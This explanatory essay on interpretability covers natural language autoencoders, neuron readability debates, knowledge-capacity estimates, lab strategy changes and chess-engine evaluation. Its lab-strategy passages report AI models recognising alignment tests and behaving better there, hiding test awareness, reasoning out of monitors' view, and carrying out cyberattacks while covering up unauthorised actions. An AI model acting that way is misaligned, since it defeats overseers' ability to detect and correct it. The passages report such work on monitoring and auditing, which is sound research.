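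Natural language autoencoders do not need known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two modified copies of a model together. One, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a few short paragraphs, and the other, the reconstructor, tries to recover h from those paragraphs alone. Training reduces the squared difference between h and the reconstruction. The design resembles a sparse autoencoder, with text in place of the list of feature strengths. Gradients cannot pass through a choice of words, so the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward for accurate reconstruction. Without initial training it produces nonsense, so the team first trained it to imitate Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation.

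The descriptions have led to at least one discovery that researchers could confirm independently. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions kept mentioning the user's supposed native language well before the model began its response. So the team looked for faulty training examples and found some in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

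They also tested whether editing a description could change the model's output. Lindsey and colleagues had used attribution graphs to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans the rhyme "rabbit" before it starts the second line of a couplet. In Opus 4.6, the verbaliser's description at the end of the first line also mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They reconstructed activations from the original and edited descriptions and added the difference to the model's own activations. About half the time, the model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house". Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which automated investigators had to find the hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a model. Without access to the training data, the investigators succeeded 12–15% of the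 time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

However, many statements in the descriptions are false. For example, a description may quote a sentence that is not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and that statements recurring over several tokens were more likely to be true. They could only check statements about the text, because there are no known correct answers for statements about what the model was thinking.

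*How robust are natural language autoencoders* raises a more serious doubt. The study trained autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, starting one from honest summaries and another from deliberately false ones. After training, the first accounted for 70% of the variation in the activations and the second for 68%, even though 99.3% of the second's statements were implausible, meaning that they were not true of the text. The first's share of plausible statements also fell during reinforcement learning, from 21% to 7.6%.

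Part of the explanation may be that the descriptions nearly always quote the last word of the text correctly, which helps a lot with reconstruction. The false statements may also vary regularly with the text, so that the reconstructor can use them as a kind of code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for codes in their own descriptions by paraphrasing them and translating them into French, which made reconstruction only slightly less accurate. But a false statement is still false after translation, and a reconstructor that has learned what it goes with can use it just as well. Anthropic's larger autoencoder made true statements much more often than the ones trained on Qwen, though its reconstructions were less accurate. As with sparse autoencoders, a good reconstruction does not guarantee that the interpretation is right.

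### The methods side by side

In the table, a causal test is one that changes something inside the network and observes the effect.

| Method | What it reads | Is the test causal? | What a person still has to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input attribution | Influence of each part of the input | No; it usually estimates effects from gradients | A baseline, and a reason why the highlighted parts matter |
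| Probe | Whether activations contain a chosen concept | No | The concept and labelled examples |
| Activation patching | Whether an activation affects the answer | Yes | A suitable pair of prompts, and the meaning of the activation |
| Sparse autoencoder | Features active at one point in the network | Only if researchers then change a feature | Labels, or a check on automatic ones, and a comparison with a random network |
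| Attribution graph | Steps from one prompt to its answer | The graph is a hypothesis; interventions on the original model test it | Labels, groups of features and a choice of interventions |
| Parameter decomposition | Components of the weights | Yes, when researchers remove a component | The meaning of each component |
| Neuron-level circuit | Neurons that produce one behaviour | Yes, by averaging the other neurons | The behaviour to study, and the role of each neuron |
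| Jacobian lens and J++ lens | Words that an activation disposes the model to say | The lens estimates average effects; exchanging concepts tests them | The relations between the words, and a judgement about which readouts are noise |
| Activation oracle or natural language autoencoder | An answer or description in sentences | Only if researchers then intervene on the model | Questions for an oracle, and independent evidence for what either one produces |

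## How much of a trained model's knowledge remains opaque?

Probes, sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs each make part of a trained network readable. How much they leave unexplained depends on how much knowledge the network holds and what counts as understanding it. Researchers have roughly estimated the amount of knowledge, but in the autumn of 2026 they publicly disagreed about how much of it people can read, with estimates ranging from about 90% to less than 0.01%.

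### How much is there to explain?

Information theory measures knowledge in bits. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers, and naming a city drawn at random from a list of 200 takes about 7.6 bits (log₂ 200). Nobody can count the bits of knowledge in ordinary text, so researchers use made-up data in experiments on how much a model can store.

In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained language models of various sizes on short biographies of large numbers of invented people. They drew each person's birth date, birthplace, university, field of study and employer at random from fixed lists. They used the probabilities each model assigned to the right answers to calculate how many bits of these random choices it had stored. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, compared with about 1 bit for models trained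 on each fact 100 times.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, John Morris and colleagues (2025) trained models on strings of random symbols rather than facts. These strings have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict one better than chance only if it has memorised it. As the researchers added more strings, the total amount that a model memorised rose and then levelled off. They took this ceiling as the model's capacity, which was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised capacity only slightly.

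For a model with 32 billion parameters, an estimate of 2 bits per parameter gives 8 gigabytes, and an estimate of 3.6 bits gives about 14 gigabytes. The weights file takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. MYCIN's 500 rules, printed in English, would probably fit into a few hundred kilobytes, so even the lower estimate is tens of thousands of times that size.

These are rough estimates. None of Morris and colleagues' models had more than 1.5 billion parameters, so applying their figure to 32 billion assumes that capacity keeps growing in proportion. Real facts also differ from random ones. Some appear thousands of times in a training set and others only once, and many can be guessed from related facts. Someone who knows that a woman grew up in Lyon can guess that she speaks French, and a model can use the same regularity without memorising her language. Networks also learn skills,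 such as conjugating verbs and adding numbers, that a count of stored biographies doesn't include. Finally, capacity is a maximum, which a particular model may not reach.

The knowledge stored in a model is not necessarily all opaque. Anyone can test whether GPT-J has learned where the Eiffel Tower is by prompting it. How the weights store that fact, and what else the same weights do, remains opaque.

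### What counts as understood?

Counting labeled units is an easy way to measure coverage, but it can overstate how much of a model is understood. An automatic system has described all 458,752 MLP neurons in one version of Llama 3.1 8B, though such labels can be vague or wrong. Heap and colleagues also found that even features from random networks, which have learned nothing, can get accurate labels.

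A harder test is to replace part of a model with its explanation and measure how much of the performance survives. Researchers often report the result as "loss recovered", which can make the explanation look better than it is. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0. Setting one layer's activations to zero raises it to 10, while replacing them with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction raises it to 2.2. The autoencoder has recovered (10 − 2.2)/(10 − 2), or 97.5%, of the loss.

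The remaining gap may still be large, because loss falls slowly as training computation increases. If each doubling of computation lowers the loss by 3%, getting from 2.2 to 2.0 takes about three doublings, so the model with the autoencoder in it performs like one trained with about a ninth of the computation. The result was similar when OpenAI put a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4 in 2024. GPT-4 then performed like a model trained with about a tenth of the computation.

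*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* proposed this way of measuring the error. In the discussion there, one commenter asked how it could be compatible with reported recovery percentages in the high 90s. Another agreed that the problem is easy to overlook but thought autoencoders could still be useful. This commenter added that converting loss into computation requires a scaling curve for the model, which is usually hard to find.

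Researchers can also count the prompts for which they can satisfactorily explain how the model reached its answer. Using attribution graphs, Lindsey and colleagues found explanations they judged satisfactory for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Those prompts were short compared with the tasks people now give Claude.

A more objective test of understanding is whether a person can predict a system's outputs. Someone who knows that the one-neuron fever classifier switches at 38 °C can predict its every decision. For larger systems, the result depends on which inputs are tested. Someone who believed that the horse classifier recognised horses by their shape could have predicted many of its answers on the original photographs, but would have been wrong about a picture that had the watermark and no horse.

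### The claim that networks are "already clean"

Most work on sparse autoencoders starts from the belief that individual neurons are too mixed up to interpret. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability startup Goodfire who previously worked at OpenAI, helped establish that belief but retracted it on 15 October 2026. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that people can understand most neurons in modern networks directly, without training a second model to untangle them. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

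Much of the essay is about InceptionV1, an image classifier that early interpretability researchers concentrated on. They could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a feature for cars in this network that seemed to spread into several unrelated neurons for dogs. They took it as a case of superposition, with the network storing the car feature in a combination of neurons for later layers to use. Cammarata now says that no later part of the network uses that combination, and that he never saw a second example. He also now thinks that the neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars detects a V shape that both have, according to an October 2026 article in Newsroom America.

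Cammarata blames the unreadable last layer on faults in the architecture. Designers have since found ways to help deep layers learn, though they weren't trying to make them readable. When Cammarata trained the model with these improvements, on the same data and at the same size, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller ones covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for all cars, where a larger one had neurons for many kinds of car. If superposition were the explanation, the small versions should have packed unrelated things together.

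Bricken and colleagues give a toy example in which a network with too few neurons lowers its loss by making one neuron fire for two features. The features in the example have nothing in common, so every pairing is equally good. This reasoning can be challenged because real features are often related. If two features predict similar next tokens, a neuron that merges them loses little information, so training should favour that pairing over an arbitrary one.

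For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A neuron in such a model can activate positively or negatively, and the two signs may stand for different things, so he counts each sign as a separate "pole". He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Counting poles instead of neurons raises the share with one main job, because a neuron whose two signs stand for unrelated things counts as two clean poles rather than one mixed neuron.

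He thinks many of the remaining oddities come from a process he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts responding to patterns related to those it already detects. One neuron detected the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and finally responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would think the patterns it responds to were unrelated.

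Studies from 2023 had come to nearly the opposite conclusion. Bricken and colleagues rated neurons in their one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most lenient measure. He attributes the difference to better tools and more modern models. In one case from the new audits, a neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated functions because the tool looked only at the text before each activation. The neuron was often predicting "boat" as the next word.

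The 90% figure also depends on whether weak activations count. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, so including weak activations lengthens the list of things it responds to. Cammarata says that the number changes with such choices, and that he would rather have left it out, but early readers wanted one. When he examined smaller sets more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97% of cases were not arbitrary mixtures.

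A reader's summary of the essay in *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) mentions two further pieces of evidence. When Cammarata restricted layers to very few neurons, the neurons seemed to stay interpretable. Sparse autoencoders also mostly found copies of neurons already in the network.

By contrast, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared the most important neurons in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. The principal components gave a more complete account of the network by two measures, and people in a user study found them easier to interpret. AlexNet is older than InceptionV1, so this result does not contradict what Cammarata found in newer designs, but it does mean that not every trained network has readable neurons.

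### Testing the labels by prediction

In November, Goodfire published the technical evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study of the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Such a model divides each MLP into many small ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token.

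The team first asked how many neurons matter at a given moment. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the experts, a different set each time, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%, which they call a modest effect. If we again assume that doubling the training computation lowers loss by 3%, this increase is about what we would expect from training the model with half the computation, although the comparison is little help in identifying which abilities suffer.

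The paper traced which earlier neurons drove a neuron when it was strongly active, and which later ones its output affected. It then grouped the activations by the similarity of these connections, rather than by topic, and called the groups modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare additional mode for tornadoes. The paper acknowledges that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

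This approach can find a common purpose behind texts that look unrelated, but it also gives researchers more freedom to decide what counts as one mode, because an imaginative enough label can unite almost anything. The prediction tests are therefore more convincing than the count of modes. AI agents experimented on each neuron and wrote a short description of it. Using only the description, a judge model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Models could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

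Random text is an easy comparison, though, so a description can score well on the test and still be too broad to predict when the neuron will fire in ordinary use. Suppose that a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and that the judge is wrong about 5% of the passages in which it fires and 5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly pick 95 of the 100 in which the neuron fires and wrongly pick 4,995 of the others, so fewer than 2% of its picks would be right.

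In a more demanding test, the researchers had a model guess a neuron's activations token by token from its description, then replaced the real activations with the guesses. Switching off a neuron makes the network's predictions worse, and in the range where the neuron is strongly active, the guesses repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture something the network uses. But the other neurons were still running normally. If guesses replaced every neuron's activations at once, the errors could compound, and the result might be much worse than 73% suggests.

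### Objections to the claim

The essay got an enthusiastic reception online, where one researcher called it a major moment in scientific history. Specialists were less enthusiastic. Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report includes three of their replies. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of explaining neural networks, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. He thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. According to an October 2026 article in IBTimes UK, he also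 thought Cammarata was using the word "readable" too loosely.

In October, the claims about language models rested on preliminary audits, and "hunch" was a fair description of them. The word fits less well after Tigges and colleagues' experiments. But those experiments do little to answer Hilton, because they concern the roles of single neurons and he was talking about how the whole network works. Cammarata concedes part of this, telling MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far and that it remains an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

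Transformers also have attention blocks and a residual stream, which may need different methods from neurons. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, regards MLPs as fairly tractable but expects researchers to need parameter decomposition for attention and another method for the residual stream. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised the work but regretted that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether the techniques suit the leading commercial models, whose architectures are secret, though the writer thought it reasonable to expect that some of them would.

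Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's commercial interest is not evidence against the findings, but it makes independent tests more valuable. Before either Goodfire text appeared, Arora and colleagues had found that circuits built from neurons can be as compact as those built from autoencoder features.

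### Larger models need more neurons

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), from the end of November, is the most direct outside test so far. It examined 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token to hold the rise in loss within Tigges and colleagues' 2.9%.

In Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, the smallest model needs 37.9% of its neurons and the largest needs 21.5%. The largest model is cleaner by this measure, but it has about 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs is about 286,000, compared with about 14,000 for the smallest. In the other three families of dense (ordinary) models, the share also fell with size while the number rose.

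| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The increases are not directly comparable, because the Gemma models cover a 100-fold range of sizes and the Granite models only a fourfold one.

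inneratom-ai also recalculated Goodfire's figure. Tigges and colleagues had kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts that the router chose, which is 7.8%. But they left on all 512 neurons in the shared expert, which processes every token, so the model was using 832 of 4,608 active neurons, or about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together and kept only the strongest, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the budget. That is still a small share, and smaller than in the largest Gemma model, but it is about 1.5 times Goodfire's figure.

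Some of the apparent cleanness of expert neurons may also come from the router, which gives each neuron only a narrow selection of text and so little chance to respond to anything else. In two other mixture-of-experts models, researchers looked only at the tokens routed to each neuron's expert and found that the neuron's strongest activations fell on just a few different tokens. The neurons looked almost as selective when the researchers ignored the router and grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method. They have not run this check on the model that Goodfire used, whose router depends much less on which token it is handling, so the same may not hold there.

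Cammarata's 90% figure is about what neurons mean, and none of this tests it. A model could need 286,000 neurons for each token and still have a clear label for every neuron. The group plans a separate study of the labels.

### How 90% and 0.01% can both be right

Most of these figures do not contradict one another, because they are shares of different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Out of what | Source |
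|---|---|---|---|
| About 90% | Neuron poles with one main job | Poles in audits of Qwen3-32B | Cammarata |
| 73% | Damage that guessed activations repair | Repairable damage from switching off a neuron | Tigges and colleagues |
| About 25% | Prompts with a satisfying explanation | Prompts that the team tried | Lindsey and colleagues |
| 21.5% | Neurons needed for one token | All MLP neurons in the largest Gemma 3 | inneratom-ai |
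| 7.8% | Expert neurons kept for one token | Neurons in the chosen experts | Tigges and colleagues |
| Under 0.01% | What researchers understand | All the inner workings of top models | Hilton, in Newsroom America |

The capacity estimates help to show that labelling a network's neurons falls far short of explaining the network. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 25,600 MLP neurons each, or about 1.6 million neurons and 3.3 million poles. If every pole had a perfect 100-character description, the descriptions would take up about 0.3 gigabytes, only 2–4% of the 8 to 14 gigabytes that a model of this size could store. The comparison is crude, but the descriptions clearly leave out the weights. Each neuron has more than 15,000 weights connecting it to the residual stream, and a sentence about what makes the neuron fire does not give their values or explain them. The attention blocks have another 6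 billion weights.

Hilton's figure looks less extreme on this scale. In a model the size of Qwen3-32B, 0.01% of the weights is about 3 million, roughly the number in 200 neurons. Someone who counts a weight as understood only when people can say what it contributes to the network's behaviour could well arrive at a similar number. His figure is still a judgement rather than a measurement, and counting labelled neurons will give a very different number for the same network.

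The length of an explanation also depends on how much of the model's behaviour it covers. Arora and colleagues needed about 200 neurons to account for a model's preference between "is" and "are" in simple sentences. The largest Gemma 3 needs 286,000 neurons to keep its whole prediction for one token nearly intact. If each neuron had a ten-word label, the list would run to almost three million words, about the length of 30 novels. Even if every label were readable, nobody could use the list to explain the prediction without summarising it, which means deciding what to leave out.

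### Two laboratories change their plans

By the time of this dispute, two of the largest interpretability teams had already moved away from trying to explain whole networks. Google DeepMind's team announced its change of course in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025). The team wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering still felt far out of reach, and that the field's successes had come from incomplete but useful understanding. It would now choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure its progress on concrete tasks.

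Their main example was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved in 0% of cases on the company's existing alignment tests, partly because it had become better at recognising them as tests. Researchers found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to this awareness. When they subtracted it, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. This did not require understanding how the rest of the network worked. In a talk about the new strategy, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) noted that this simple intervention had worked better than more complex methods.

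The team's own experience with sparse autoencoders was another reason. It spent much of 2024 improving the tradeoff between reconstruction accuracy and the number of active features, but could not tell how useful a given reduction in error was. It learned more from tasks with a clear result. The researchers had expected a probe built on an autoencoder's features to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but it mostly did not. Attempts to make models forget chosen information had similarly poor results. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarized Nanda's view as being that the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

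The announcement itself is more cautious. It leaves open that ambitious reverse-engineering could work with more time and investment, and it does not say that others should stop. Some readers thought the team was giving up too much. One argued that the most important discoveries rarely come from people who ask in advance what use they will be, and that nobody could have predicted the effects of Newton's or Darwin's theories before they existed. Another replied that nearly all progress comes from modest steps. Cammarata's essay, ten months later, is partly a bet that the first reader was right. If he is right about neurons, much of the earlier failure came from studying autoencoders instead of the networks themselves.

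Anthropic's team described a similar shift on 3 December 2026, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Its main goal had been to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. Over the previous year, it had turned to work likely to help with safety within about 6 to 18 months, and to describing what models do at several levels of detail. One reason is that Claude and other systems have carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. The company needs to know what led to such incidents and cannot wait for a complete theory of the network.

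Another reason is that the easiest source of information about a model's reasoning, its chain of thought, shows only the steps that the model writes down. Current models usually write out this working before answering a difficult question, and people or other models can check it for signs of trouble. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released to all users in November with extra safeguards against misuse (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI has likewise reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

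A model's unwritten thoughts can matter for safety as well as for solving problems. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their natural language autoencoders to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and they confirmed these findings with independent methods. Someone reading only the model's written reasoning would have missed these cases.

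Anthropic's answer is to put more work into monitors that inspect a model's activations while it runs. Each monitor needs a reliable signal for one thing, such as deception or awareness of being tested, so it can work while most of the network remains unexplained. But its builders have to know which signals to look for, and the model may represent the same thing differently in situations they did not test.

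## What does chess show, where both kinds of knowledge have done the same job?

Chess is a good place to compare human-engineered and learned knowledge. Programmers spent decades turning what players know about the game into formulas, and later programs learned to do the same job from data. The rules stayed the same throughout, and anyone can find out which of two programs is stronger by having them play each other. The programmers' formulas also provide a list of signals to look for, whereas people who build activation monitors for language models have to choose the signals themselves.

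### Scoring a position

A chess program needs an evaluation function, which takes a position and returns a number for how good it is for one side. A very small hand-written one could add up three differences between White and Black:

score = 1 × material + 0.3 × king safety + 0.05 × mobility

Material is the total value of a side's pieces, with a pawn worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. King safety is the number of pawns sheltering the king, and mobility is the number of legal moves. Suppose White is a pawn down but has three sheltering pawns to Black's one, and 12 more legal moves. With weights of 0.3 for king safety and 0.05 for mobility, the score is −1 + (0.3 × 2) + (0.05 × 12) = 0.2, a slight advantage for White. A player can follow this calculation and dispute it. If the weight for mobility were 0.02, for example, the score would be −0.16 and Black would be ahead.

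To choose a move, the program also has to search. Suppose White can play A or B, and Black has two replies to each. The replies to A lead to scores of −3 and 0.9, and the replies to B lead to 0.2 and 0.1. Black will pick the lower score each time, so A is worth −3, B is worth 0.1, and the program plays B. If it examines B first, it can reject A as soon as it finds the reply worth −3, without looking at the other one. Alpha-beta search applies this shortcut throughout a tree of possible moves.

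### Why nobody could have followed Deep Blue

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, contained a lot of human knowledge, and people sometimes describe it as a set of if-then rules that a grandmaster could have followed. Its designers said at Hot Chips, a conference on chip design, that they aimed to build in every evaluation term from the chess books, along with terms to deal with every known weakness of computer players. They also left room for extra hardware in case new weaknesses appeared.

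But these terms only contributed to a score, and Deep Blue chose its moves by comparing the scores of many positions. Its 30 computers, each with 16 chess chips, together examined an average of 200 million positions per second. At three minutes per move, the machine would examine 36 billion positions, which would take a person checking one per second over 1,100 years.

MYCIN could answer a HOW query by citing the few rules that had led to a conclusion. Deep Blue's engineers could have printed the predicted line of play and its final score, but the basis for rejecting the other moves was spread over billions of positions. By Lipton's definitions, the evaluation was largely decomposable, because each term had a meaning, but nobody could simulate the program.

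### Stockfish replaces its evaluation

Stockfish, a free chess program developed by volunteers, originally had a similar design. According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), Stockfish 8, the version that AlphaZero defeated, combined a heavily optimised alpha-beta search with a hand-crafted evaluation. People chose the concepts in the evaluation, but its numbers reflected game results as well as expert belief, because the developers tested and tuned it on Fishtest, a system that plays thousands of games between versions of the program.

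On 6 August 2020 the developers added a second evaluation, a small neural network called an NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network), a type first used for shogi. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* explains that the network takes basic facts about the position as input instead of expert concepts. Its creators trained it on evaluations of millions of positions from moderate-depth searches. It runs quickly on an ordinary processor, partly because a typical move changes only some of its inputs, so the program can reuse the rest of the calculation.

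The same alpha-beta search could use either evaluation, so comparing them was close to a controlled experiment. In 60,000 fast games against the hand-written evaluation, the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. It scored 63% of the points, equivalent to a lead of 93 Elo, the standard measure of playing strength. In another 40,000 games with more time and processing power, its lead was 89 Elo.

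The network may have learned much of its chess from the evaluation it beat. Before the network, Stockfish had only the hand-written evaluation, so the training scores probably came from that evaluation combined with search. If so, the network is like the fever classifier, which recovered the physicians' rule from their labels. The network could still outplay the hand-written evaluation because search reveals consequences several moves ahead, and the network learned to estimate the result of that search from the position alone.

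The developers kept the old evaluation at first. *Stockfish NNUE* describes a change later that August that gained about 20 Elo by using the network when material was fairly even and the faster hand-written evaluation when it was not. Stockfish 12 was the first official release to include the network.

Stockfish's developers deleted its hand-written evaluation on 11 July 2023, the date of the build in *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux, compiled by Joost VandeVondele* (2023). Chessprogramming wiki's *Stockfish* places the deletion in Stockfish 16, but that version came out earlier, on 30 June.

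Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* reproduces the Stockfish developers' reasons for removing the program's old evaluation. They considered it probably the best of its class, but it took up about a quarter of the code and had become unimportant for playing strength. They had kept it unchanged for five releases, hoping it would lead to new inputs for the network or improvements to the search, but it never did. By the end, Stockfish used it only when one side was so far ahead in material that speed mattered more than accuracy. In 100,000 test games, the version without it scored 49.7% of the points, a loss of 2.35 Elo. Two more tests of the same size showed a loss of about 1.7 Elo.

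None of these reasons concerns whether people can understand the program, but some users cared about that. In the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, one user argued that comparing the two evaluations had helped people work out what the network was doing, and asked why the old one could not remain as an option. Another called the network a black box that provided strength without style. A third ran Stockfish 16 without its network and estimated that it was 30–40 Elo stronger at blitz than the last version before the network. The hand-written evaluation had not changed in that time, so the improvement probably came from the search.

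### Stockfish's concepts inside AlphaZero

Researchers also used Stockfish's old evaluation as a list of human concepts to look for in other programs. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, searched for the evaluation's terms in AlphaZero's network. AlphaZero had learned chess only by playing against itself, so it could not have picked up an idea such as king safety from human games.

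The team took positions from 100,000 human games and used Stockfish 8's formulas to calculate the value of each concept in each position. They added 116 concepts of their own, most of them simpler, such as whether a piece is pinned. Then they trained a separate linear probe to predict each concept from the activations at each layer, and repeated this with versions of the network saved during a million training steps.

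For concepts with a range of values, they measured success with r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average. Suppose two positions have true scores of 2 and −2, and the probe predicts 1 and −1. The squared errors add up to 2, while guessing the average of 0 both times would give 8, so r² is 1 − 2/8, or 0.75.

Probes for Stockfish's total score had a very low r² early in AlphaZero's training, but r² exceeded 0.75 after ten layers once the network had trained for 64,000 steps. This improvement matters because Heap and colleagues found that even random networks can produce features with accurate labels. Since the same probes failed on a barely trained network, their later success must come from what AlphaZero learned.

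The team also predicted AlphaZero's forecast of who would win from a weighted sum of the hand-written terms, much like the three-term example. Material began to matter at about 16,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed from about 32,000, and control of space came late and never had much weight. A separate calculation used only the numbers of pieces. By 128,000 steps, the piece values it produced had come close to those that beginners learn.

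Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, reached similar conclusions from the games alone. Before seeing the other results, he looked at 100 games between each pair of successive versions. He thought the understanding of material was crude in the version from 16,000 steps and solid in the one from 32,000. In his view, the main advantage of the version from 64,000 steps was its understanding of king safety.

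AlphaZero's openings developed differently from human players' openings. In the earliest recorded games, people nearly always began by moving the king's pawn two squares, and they adopted other first moves over the following centuries. AlphaZero began by giving all 20 possible first moves about the same probability and then narrowed them down. Its preferences could also vary between training runs. In one position from the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, it came to prefer one standard reply in two of four runs and another in the other two.

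### What the probes missed

An r² of 0.75 leaves a quarter of the variation in Stockfish's score unexplained, and some of that variation had a pattern. Among the probe's most extreme errors in one layer, the team found 12 positions where the prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's search continues through a series of captures before it relies on the evaluation, so the evaluation doesn't have to account for a queen that is about to be taken. AlphaZero's search does not do this, so its network has to account for the threat. The probe's errors were therefore partly due to a difference in how the two programs divide the work between evaluation and search.

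Other gaps are harder to explain. The probes could barely predict some facts about pawns, such as how many stand on squares of the same colour as a bishop. This may be because each probe could use only a small share of the activations, while information about pawns may be spread over many of them. Threats and imbalances in material were easier to predict from early layers than from later ones. The network may discard this information after using it, or store it in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

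McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes show only correlation. A probe for king safety may be detecting something else that usually accompanies it. Changing one concept alone to test its effect is difficult in chess because the concepts are entangled. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from check, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king.

AlphaZero also played better than any human, so it might well have learned concepts that are absent from Stockfish's list, which these probes would miss.

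### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to find such ideas and teach them to people. They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo apart, chose different moves. These disagreements were likely to involve something the program had learned late in training.

For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it rejected. They assumed that some concept explained the preference, and looked for a weighted sum of activations that was higher at every step of the preferred line than at the same step of the rejected lines. Suppose that three activations are (2, 1, 5) and then (3, 1, 4) on the preferred line, and (1, 1, 5) and then (1, 2, 4) on a rejected one. The first activation alone separates the two lines, so the method would give weight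 only to that activation. It favours simple sums because a complicated one is more likely to fit a single position by accident.

The team tested whether each concept could be taught to a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving the concept. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on others, which eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. For the remaining concepts, students trained on the concept's own positions improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

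They then checked whether the remaining concepts were new. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network, and worked out the main patterns of activation in each set. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it more accurately than those from human games, which removed another 27.1%. Because this test is relative, a concept could pass because it is less prominent in human games, even if some players have had the idea.

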